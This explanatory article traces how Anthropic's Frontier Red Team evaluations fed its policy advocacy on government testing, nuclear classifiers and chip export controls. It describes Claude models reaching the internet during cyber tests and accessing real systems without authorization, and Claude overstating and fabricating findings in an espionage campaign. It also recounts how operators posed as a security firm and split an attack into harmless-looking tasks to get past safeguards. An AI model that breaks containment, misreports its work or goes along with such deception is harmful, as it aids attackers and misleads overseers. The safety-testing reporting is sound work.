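# How Anthropic has used Frontier Red Team findings in its national-security policy advocacy

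## The Frontier Red Team and the evidence it produces

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the company's Claude models for capabilities that bear on national security, especially in biology, cyberattack and autonomous operation, and publishes much of what it finds. Anthropic has cited the team's results when lobbying in Washington for more government capacity to test AI models, tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips abroad, and closer work with the national laboratories.

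The requests go to several offices. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) collected public comments for the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, and Anthropic submitted one in March 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Commerce Department also administers export controls, which require permission to send listed goods or technology abroad or to give foreign nationals access to them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in the Department of Energy, is responsible for nuclear weapons.

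The team's basic tool is the capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. Testers often compare the model's score with that of human experts. Some of the team's studies measure uplift, or how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Anthropic compares people who have Claude with people who have only the internet, because a model can do well on a virology quiz and still give a novice little help beyond what a search engine would provide.

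### A testing team in the policy division

Logan Graham, who had spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology, helped found the team in 2022, according to *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, Fortune, 2025). The formal team may be slightly newer, because *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, which Anthropic wrote after July 2023, describes a former UK government official as still "launching a new research team" for this work. The practice goes back to a biology project described in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), in which Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts probing one of its models. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards might pose a national-security risk within two to three years, and it briefed government on the details.

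The team has stayed small. Schechner, of the Wall Street Journal, reported 11 members in December 2024, and Goldman reported about 15 in September 2025. Heaton, a team member, described its structure in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (2025). It had sub-teams for autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity, alongside engineers who build and run the tests that Anthropic's safety policy requires. The duties he listed include building safe demonstrations of dangerous capabilities to show to "experts and stakeholders", so communicating the findings was part of the job from early on.

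An ordinary security red team plays the attacker against its own organization to find holes in the defenses. Graham told Goldman that his team exists to protect society from Anthropic's own products, by finding out what the models can do before those abilities become dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for similar dangers, but their red teams sit closer to technical security and research. Anthropic put its team in the policy division under Jack Clark, a co-founder, and gave it an explicit duty to publicize its findings. Most of the company's other safety staff reported to the technical leadership. (From the inside the line looked less sharp: Heaton placed the team in both the policy and the research organizations.)

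Clark called the placement a "very intentional decision". He said the team generates evidence for the company's own choices and for public debate, and that publishing it should draw other people into work on the same risks. Graham said he knew of no other team whose job is to find such risks quickly and tell the world about them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) gives his claim some support. It compares seven developers and lists one controlled human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

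Several people outside Anthropic whom Goldman interviewed also saw an advantage for the company. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defense-technology executive, said that companies that build their strategy around safety and transparency help shape the rules, which affects who gets the most valuable deployments. Jen Weedon, who studies red teaming at Columbia University, thought the placement probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington and "shows how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has gone much further and accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of scaring lawmakers into rules that would hurt Anthropic's rivals. Amodei called that "an outrageous lie". Nvidia has its own stake, since it sells the chips that export controls restrict.

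These accounts are compatible. Clark expects the work to lead to a far larger market for AI, though he says safety is the main purpose. An accurate test result can also be good advertising. The team also publishes less alarming material. In August 2025, it reported on its blog that Claude often placed in the top quarter of hacking competitions designed for people but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest problems.

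A more practical difficulty is checking the results. Clark told Goldman that the forecast of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" in Anthropic's White House submissions comes directly from the kinds of tests the team runs. He trusts the scores because the tests have never been on the internet, so no model can have learned the answers. That is a sound reason to keep a test private, but it means officials reading the forecast have to take the scores on trust.

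In March 2026, Anthropic moved the red team and two other research teams into a new Anthropic Institute under Clark, who took the title Head of Public Benefit. The Institute started with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Sarah Heck, a former National Security Council official, took over Public Policy as a separate team, and Anthropic named export controls among its priorities. That team drafts the proposals the company sends to lawmakers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). In 2025, one executive oversaw both the red team and the policy staff who argued from its findings, but the two groups were in different units by the time of the 2026 disputes over the Mythos and Fable models.

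The separation is only partial. On the team's page, Anthropic still says its researchers translate technical findings into evidence for decision-makers in national security and policy. Revell (2026) reported for Fox Business, in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, that Graham, who still led the team in July 2026, was by then publicly calling for industry-wide safety standards.

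### What the team had found by March 2025

On March 19, 2025, Anthropic published *Progress from our Frontier Red Team*, a summary of a year's testing across four model releases. It is the main public statement of the evidence behind that year's advocacy, but it is now dated, since the newest model it covers is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic's technical report on that model, gives fuller scores, some of which make the progress look more gradual.

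The hacking results come mostly from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player finds and exploits a planted weakness in software to recover a hidden code. In less than a year, Claude went from solving under a quarter of a public set written for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of it. On Cybench, a harder public set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, compared with about 5% for Anthropic's best model a year earlier. Anthropic described the year's progress as a move from high-school to undergraduate level. It also wrote new challenges to make sure the model had not seen the answers in training.

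According to the system card, Anthropic ran 34 of Cybench's 40 challenges, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 15 of them at least once, compared with 14 for the previous model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By that count, most of the year's gain came before the newest model. Anthropic noted that its assessment of the threat did not rest on Cybench. On Anthropic's own, more realistic challenges, the new model solved 13 of 23 easy tasks and 4 of 13 medium ones, up from 11 and 2. The testers left out the hardest tasks because success on the medium ones was so inconsistent.

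Contest puzzles also differ greatly from real attacks, in which the intruder has to explore an unfamiliar network and move through it in stages. The team worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to test Claude on simulated networks of up to about 50 machines. The models could not succeed on their own. With purpose-built software tools that handled the low-level steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet met every objective in two of three networks in at least one of five tries. Anthropic cautioned that the tools did not yet work outside these scenarios, and it did not see the result as a sign of immediate harm.

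The most striking result in biology came from a test of virology lab troubleshooting designed by the biosecurity organization SecureBio. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class virologists to scoring comfortably above them. According to the card, though, the human experts did well only on questions within their own narrow specialties. A model with broad knowledge can therefore outscore them without matching any of them in their own specialty. The card also shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same as its predecessor. On other tests, the model beat experts at planning one common kind of DNA work but did worse than they did at reading scientific figures.

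The team ran small controlled trials to find out whether such knowledge helps anyone do harm. Participants had 12 hours over two days to draft a plan, on paper only, for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Outside participants, supplied by the company Sepal AI, averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27% without it and 57% with it, and one employee reached 91%. Even the highest-scoring plan from anyone with access to a model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world.

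Anthropic judged these scores against limits in its Responsible Scaling Policy, internal rules from 2023 that sort models into AI Safety Levels. Every model it had released up to then was at Level 2 or lower. The policy requires stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once a model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The card reports where Claude 3.7 Sonnet stood.

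| Biology test | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial: average score with the model | 50% (outside participants), 57% (employees) | 80% indicates ASL-3; below 50% suggests that several key steps are wrong |
| Controlled trial: score relative to internet only | about 2.1 times | up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk |
| Long virology task in 13 parts | 69.7% | below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in |
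| Specialist questions where the model did better than experts | 17 of 33 | 27 of 33 |

No score reached the upper limit, but the virology task score fell in the range where Anthropic's own rules call for more testing. The trial is also less precise than its averages suggest. Anthropic gave the model-assisted scores as 50% plus or minus 21 points for outside participants and 57% plus or minus 20 for employees, and it did not state how many people took part. For the later Claude Opus 4 trial, the Future of Life Institute gives groups of 8 to 10. Uplift would have exceeded 2.8 times if the average had been about 67% among outside participants or 76% among employees. If the ranges are margins of error on the averages, both include those scores. The trial is decent evidence that the model helped novices somewhat with planning, but weak evidence of how much. Anthropic acknowledged that it did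 not know how uplift on paper translates into uplift in the world.

Anthropic wrote that its models showed "early warning" signs of rapid progress but fell short of the thresholds at which it would consider them to create substantially elevated risks to national security. It said equipment, physical constraints and human skill remained significant barriers. In the same post, it called deeper collaboration between AI companies and governments "essential" and cited its work with the NNSA as proof that such collaboration is possible. Since February 2024 the agency has tested Claude for nuclear and radiological knowledge in a classified environment. It passes only high-level metrics and guidance back to Anthropic, which does not publish the results. The government therefore knows more than Anthropic does about nuclear risk, and the public has very little information beyond Goldman's report that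 the models did not give away sensitive information.

The chief executive and a designated safety officer set a model's safety level after the red team writes a report and a separate Anthropic team criticizes it. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in May 2025 that senior safety staff had warned Amodei in mid-February, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that the model might help someone create a bioweapon. Red team members offered to work through the nights and settle the matter in 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer. After almost a week they concluded that the model was less capable than the safety staff had feared, and Anthropic released it a little late.

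Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the test of the company's seriousness is whether it will put its policy team's concerns ahead of its business. A short delay is a small sacrifice by that standard, but it shows that the team's findings could hold up a product and were not produced only for outsiders.

### Claude Opus 4 and AI Safety Level 3

Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the stricter safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, a TIME article by Perrigo, reports that Opus 4 advised novices more effectively than earlier models in internal testing. The new measures included stronger protection against theft of the model's parameters, classifiers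 that screen conversations in real time, access controls, and rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards.

Anthropic called this decision "precautionary and provisional" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Goldman described the ASL-3 label as a stronger claim, that the model significantly enhances a user's ability to obtain or produce such weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one, so the label is not proof that Claude can help build a weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, asked whether the company's evaluations supported even Anthropic's weaker claim.

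The policy behind the label has since changed. The Next Web reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's central commitment, a 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures. The models have changed far more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not get through a practice network without special tools. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

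## The March 2025 White House submission and the case for government testing

On March 6, 2025, ten days after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic sent OSTP ten pages of recommendations for the AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) covered six areas, starting with government testing. The company wanted federal agencies to be able to quickly assess any powerful model, American or foreign, for uses and misuses relevant to national security. It cited tests of dangerous capabilities only in this area, not in its proposals on chips, energy or federal use of AI.

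### Two tests and a forecast

Anthropic told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to help with parts of biological weapons development. The Frontier Red Team produced this evidence with help from Deloitte and SecureBio, and a footnote in the submission cites the system card, which contains many of the scores. Outsiders can compare those scores with Anthropic's thresholds but cannot rerun the tests. Anthropic withheld some results and thresholds as too sensitive to publish, though it gave its complete assessment to the outside experts and government institutes that tested the model.

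The size of the improvements depends on the comparison. The new model performed about as well as its immediate predecessor in the planning trial, on a set of questions about biological weapons, and in virology. Deloitte's experts, who tested the model over three days, found it sometimes more accurate than the older one, but it still made errors that would have prevented success in the real world.

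The submission omitted the conclusion Anthropic had already drawn from these results, that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds. Thirteen days later, Anthropic wrote in its public summary of the red team's work that its models "cannot reliably guide a novice malicious actor through key practical steps" in acquiring a biological weapon. The two documents are consistent, since a model can improve quickly and still be well short of dangerous. But an official who read only the submission would have learned that the model had improved without learning how far it still was from being dangerous.

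Anthropic also claims in the submission that exercises with the US and UK government institutes had "validated" the findings. The footnote cites the June 2024 announcement of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared eight months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet and so cannot document a test of the newer model. Anthropic may have meant it only as a reference for the partnership. The system card confirms that both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release, but it includes none of their results. Anthropic also uses weaker wording there, saying that the testing "contributed to our understanding" of the model's capabilities.

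The institutes did publish scores for an earlier model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST, the Commerce Department standards agency that houses the US institute, reported that the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best other model tested. The UK institute reported that Claude led on the institute's own easier tasks, 36% to 29%. Comparable biology figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have let readers judge whether "validated" was accurate.

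Anthropic's other test concerned R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic found that R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. The submission does not identify the team that ran the test, the number of questions or the scores of other models, and the claim has no footnote. Outsiders can try a similar test on R1, but they cannot repeat Anthropic's without those details.

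The R1 result measures willingness to answer, not ability to help. Anthropic acknowledged in the same passage that R1 did not show capabilities of direct concern for national security. The example still helps the company's case because American developers give the institutes early access under voluntary agreements, whereas a foreign open-weight model can appear online without notice, and nobody can recall it. If a later model were as willing as R1 and much better at biology, the government would want to find out within days.

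In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person working at a computer, work through complex tasks for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines. In a summary on its website, Anthropic was firmer, saying it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

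In the submission, Anthropic based this forecast on "current research trajectories" and pointed to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The web summary also cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding tool Claude Code as evidence. Neither document mentions the red team's unpublished tests, which Clark later described to Goldman as the direct source of the forecast. He said that some were complex, multi-step cyberattack tasks and that scores kept rising. Those results are good evidence of progress in hacking, but much weaker evidence about when a model will match a Nobel laureate in biology, and Anthropic did not explain in either document how it got from one to the other. Outsiders can compare the forecast with events, because the period it covers has begun and its criteria are fairly specific.

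### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic did not ask the White House to make testing compulsory. It argued that developers, itself included, should have to test their systems if there is evidence that those systems pose critical national-security risks. Officials cannot make that decision without evidence, so the government must first be able to produce it and weigh it. Anthropic therefore asked the administration to:

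- keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department and build on the agreements it had signed with AI companies;
- direct NIST to develop national-security evaluations and a protocol for systematic testing, together with developers and in consultation with the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and others;
- make sure the government has the classified cloud and on-site computing it needs to test powerful models thoroughly;
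- build a federal team that combines national-security knowledge with technical expertise in AI.

The evidence is strong enough to support these requests, because a government does not need proof that a model is dangerous to want its own way of testing it. The gaps in the public record help Anthropic's case, since officials who cannot rerun the company's tests have to trust a firm with a commercial interest in the results. The evidence does not support compulsory testing, because by Anthropic's own account its models did not yet create substantially elevated risks, so the condition it set for a legal requirement was not met.

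One weakness of the proposal is that the institute's agreements with developers were voluntary, so a company could refuse to let the government test its model. Goldman quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who told the Wall Street Journal that he did not think there was a method of "safely and effectively testing these kinds of systems". If he is right, more staff and computing will be of limited help, and the hard part will be developing the evaluations.

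### Nuclear testing and the national laboratories

Anthropic asked almost nothing of the national laboratories in the submission and never named them. It mentioned the Department of Energy, which oversees them, once, in a section on protecting AI companies from theft and misuse. There it suggested that the department and the Director of National Intelligence study security requirements for highly autonomous models. Anthropic did not mention the NNSA, although the agency had been testing Claude for about a year. The company argued for this kind of collaboration elsewhere and based its argument on the nuclear work.

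The government had to run the tests of nuclear weapons knowledge itself because of secrecy. US law can restrict information about nuclear weapons even when a private person has worked it out from public sources. *AI “Born Secret”?*, an article on the Atomic Energy Act from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who showed in 1976 how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that wrote its own test of weapons knowledge could face the same restrictions. Without access to the secrets, it also could not be sure which answers were right.

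Anthropic therefore leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the NNSA, whose staff adapted methods from the company's work on other weapons. After a year of tests, the two sides began building a safeguard, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The agency drew up a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and it kept the list at a classification level that let Anthropic use it. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Anthropic credited the national laboratories as co-developers but did not describe their part in the work.

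The NNSA and Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process. In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

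Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, since every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. If the test used about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or slightly more. Even a low false-alarm rate matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 mistaken flags for every correct one.

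Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic had already begun using the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic. The classifier mistakenly flagged some conversations that were only about current events in the Middle East, and a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then cleared them. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic did not publish error rates for real traffic.

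Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the whole exercise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect. The Phillips case gives some reason to doubt this, because he worked from public information that a model could also learn. The NNSA's test results would help settle the disagreement, but they are not public.

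In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that the partnership model "can be replicated in other national security domains", and it planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the nuclear case is unusual because a single part of the government holds both the secrets and the expertise. Much of the relevant biology, by contrast, is published, and Anthropic was able to test its models with a consulting firm and a private biosecurity organization. Government biologists could still add a lot, especially where they know of classified threats, but the legal reason for leaving the tests to them is weaker.

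### What the government institutes found in 2025

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) provided better support for the March argument. The two institutes had tested the filters that Anthropic uses to detect and block jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should stop. They tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

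Anthropic gave the testers much more access than ordinary users get. The testers had models with no safeguards, full safeguards, and levels in between, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against the defenses. They also had design documents, a record of known weaknesses, and direct access to the filters' scores. The teams were in contact every day at critical points.

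The government testers found a range of weaknesses that Anthropic had missed, both before and after the models' release. Anthropic fixed some of them individually, but one attack led it to restructure its safeguards, because a narrow fix would have left similar attacks possible. Anthropic is the source for this account and chose which findings to describe. The tests examined how well the safeguards worked, so they cannot confirm what Anthropic had told the White House about Claude's skill in biology.

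### The response from Washington

By then, the US AI Safety Institute had been renamed CAISI. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on June 3, Lutnick announced the change and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for far too long. The institute stayed inside NIST and kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for national-security risks.

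The terms were narrower than Anthropic had proposed. CAISI was to lead "unclassified evaluations" and focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons. For other work, it would coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

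Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties and industry. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie's reading fits the statement better on whether the government would keep testing models, but Carvao is more persuasive about the administration's purpose.

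The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, has a section on evaluating national-security risks in frontier models. It puts CAISI in charge of the evaluations, in partnership with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The plan also calls for CAISI to assess foreign models, and to build and update evaluations with national-security agencies and research institutions. It calls for agencies including CAISI and the Department of Energy to recruit leading AI researchers. Elsewhere, the plan encourages agencies to adopt classified computing for AI. These provisions at least partly cover each of Anthropic's four requests, but they do not require developers to submit to tests.

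The national laboratories have no named role in the evaluation section, though they appear in passages about automated science labs and training students. The Department of Energy does have a part in developing the science of evaluation and in paying for secure places to try out AI systems. The administration also gave NIST the job of checking Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Anthropic had not proposed this.

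Anthropic welcomed the plan and said that many of its recommendations "reflect" the March submission. It praised the plan's support for CAISI, urged further investment in it, and repeated the warning about biological weapons. Anthropic had reported the "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March, but in July it attributed them to "advanced AI systems" in general and cited its own submission, which had no comparable result for any other company's model. Anthropic also wanted the government to require developers to report publicly on their safety testing, and it said the plan should have done more on this. It objected to the administration's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

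The overlap between the submission and the plan is poor evidence that Anthropic caused it. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Two policy research groups, the Institute for Progress and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked for similar things. The Center for Health Security points out that the plan's provision on testing agrees with both the June announcement of CAISI and an earlier National Security Memorandum on AI. That memorandum dates from October 2024, before the comment period, and Anthropic cited it in the submission. At most, Anthropic added well-informed support for a position that already had backing inside the government.

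A year later, the government had some of the testing capacity. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists CAISI evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It also lists a preliminary assessment, conducted with the UK institute, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. These tests are close to what Anthropic had wanted after R1. The NNSA had also opened its first enterprise cloud for secret and restricted nuclear data, though it published no figures on use or performance. The public record did not yet show how agencies were using CAISI's findings when buying AI systems or protecting critical infrastructure.

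## From cyber findings to chip export controls

Anthropic had developed most of its chip proposals before it connected them to any test of model capabilities. In the March 2025 submission, Anthropic asked the White House to control exports of the H20, which Nvidia could sell to China because it fell outside existing limits. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 at the first stage of training a model, but it excels at generating text. Developers need a lot of generated text for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

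The other proposals dealt mainly with smuggling. The Commerce Department's Diffusion Rule put few restrictions on close allies, strict ones on adversaries such as China, and a cap on chip sales to most other countries. A buyer in one of those countries could still order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without government review. Anthropic wanted a lower threshold because smugglers could split a large purchase into several orders that each fell below it. It wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US government before they hosted data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It also asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, and for limits on exporting the parameters of certain models.

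Anthropic cited no red-team result in that part of the submission. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on April 29, does cite the team, but only in a background passage on the risks of AI, which repeats the team's findings on hacking and biology. A footnote adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could still give only limited help, a caveat missing from the White House submission.

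Anthropic based its case for the chip proposals on computing power. Models improve as developers train them with more of it, and Chinese developers were short of it. Anthropic cited an estimate by Epoch AI that since late 2021 American labs had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold. It also quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who called the embargo on advanced chips his company's main constraint. These arguments do not depend on the red team's findings, which only help explain why it matters who gets the best models.

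Some of Anthropic's evidence on chip smuggling was poor. Anthropic mentioned processors hidden in a fake pregnancy belly, but the article it cited is about more than 200 ordinary Intel processors, not AI chips. In another example, smugglers moved 53,000 chips worth $12 million, or about $226 each, while an H100 costs more than $23,000 by Anthropic's own figures. A third example was far more relevant. Prosecutors in Singapore alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips, and Anthropic described the fraud as a scheme to supply DeepSeek.

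Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a public summary, repeated the story of the fake belly and another about chips packed with live lobsters. Nvidia told CNBC that American firms should concentrate on innovation rather than "tell tall tales" about such things. Anthropic had not invented the incidents, since the press had reported both, but repeating them made it easy for Nvidia to criticize the company.

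### What the red team measured at DeepSeek

By September 2025, Anthropic was using Frontier Red Team results directly in its argument about chip export controls. In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark (2025) reported the team's estimate that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead over Chinese developers from 18 months to 6. The team had also tested R1-0528, a May 2025 update, and found it about six months behind in most areas. The update was better at hacking than the original R1 but generally worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

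Clark wrote that neither version created materially new national-security risks. He then urged Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the infrastructure it would need to overtake American developers. An estimate of the American lead is relevant to that request because the controls are meant to preserve the lead, but it does not show what produced the lead. R1 narrowed the gap while controls were already in force, and Clark explained that DeepSeek had probably bought its chips before the government tightened the rules in October 2023. If so, the 2025 tests came too early to show the controls' full effect.

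Clark also gave figures on how often models refused to help with biological weapons. R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 questions that experts had rated as concerning, and two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. By this count Claude answered about half of them, although Representative Haley Stevens had said in her question that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. The comparison between the models is also a weak argument for export controls, since a shortage of chips does not make a model more likely to refuse.

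### The espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a case that made its argument for chip export controls much stronger. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. It says Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

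The operators told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defenses, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source security software.

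Anthropic credited the investigation to its Threat Intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse and is part of the company's Safeguards organization. The Frontier Red Team did not make the discovery. The campaign shows what one group did with Claude, which is in some ways better evidence than a score on a capability evaluation. But there was no comparison group, so the share of work that Claude did does not measure uplift. The same hackers might have broken into some of these organizations without Claude, only more slowly.

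### The case before Congress in December 2025

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on December 2. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He argued that China already led in electricity and manufacturing, had a strong pool of talent, and lagged meaningfully only in computing power. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many of them.

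Chhabra asked the government to keep blocking exports of chips, including the H200, that are close in performance to Nvidia's newest Blackwell line. He also wanted tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, an end to remote access to American computing power, and common standards for trusted AI among allies. His security evidence was the espionage campaign, which he called "a harbinger, not an anomaly"; he cited no red-team test.

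Graham, the head of the red team, testified to two House Homeland Security subcommittees on December 17. The hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains his three immediate requests: rapid government testing of models, with a permanent legal basis for CAISI; better channels for AI companies and the government to share threat intelligence; and for industry to give people who defend computer systems access to capable models.

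He described his team's hacking results only as a trend. Two years earlier, models had failed most basic tasks. In 2024 they began to complete them reliably, and in 2025 they beat people in some head-to-head competitions. This trend supports all three requests, since defenders and officials need to know when attackers are about to get better tools. It does not by itself support a policy on chips, because the team had mostly tested Claude.

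In his testimony, Graham raised chip controls after his three requests, as part of what he called the strategic picture. Later, in a written answer to Representative James Walkinshaw's question about quantum computing, he again listed three recommendations from his testimony, but replaced help for defenders with export controls. He called export controls "the single most important structural safeguard we have".

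### Graham's argument, step by step

Graham argued that the attackers used an American model because American models were the best, which he attributed to export controls that had kept China short of computing power. Since the attackers had to use Claude, Anthropic could see them, stop them and warn the government. If the United States relaxed the controls, Chinese developers could build models that were just as good at hacking but had no such safeguards. In that case, he wrote, "We simply won't see the attacks coming."

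The red team's tests of DeepSeek gave Anthropic good reason to think Claude was the better tool, but Anthropic knew less about why the attackers chose Claude. It acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude, so it could not tell whether the group also used other models. Graham himself thought many existing models could soon support such an attack. The role of export controls is even harder to establish. Liang's complaints and Epoch AI's figures make it plausible that the controls held Chinese developers back, but neither shows how much of the gap in hacking skill the controls caused.

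The claim that Anthropic could see the attackers is the best supported, because it did catch them. But Anthropic took up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack to do so, and by then some intrusions had succeeded. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams for later use. Representative Seth Magaziner asked Graham why detection had taken so long, and suggested that a request to find weaknesses in a system should be flagged immediately. Graham replied that the attackers had hidden where they were connecting from and had broken up the work to disguise its purpose.

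This benefit is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other policies. The company bars users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms based there. Chhabra wanted Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry. If such bans worked perfectly, Chinese hackers would have to use models that Anthropic cannot monitor, though Anthropic could still reasonably prefer that they have a worse tool.

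Graham predicted the effects of looser controls but did not estimate how much hacking ability a given number of H200s would provide. Attackers also need only a model that is good enough for the job, not the best one. And if Anthropic can no longer see an attack, the target's security staff may still notice it. Michael Coates, a venture investor and former Twitter security chief who testified alongside Graham, made a more modest version of the argument. He said that as China reaches the same capabilities with its own technology, American companies lose the ability to put safeguards in place.

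### Chinese open-weight models in 2026

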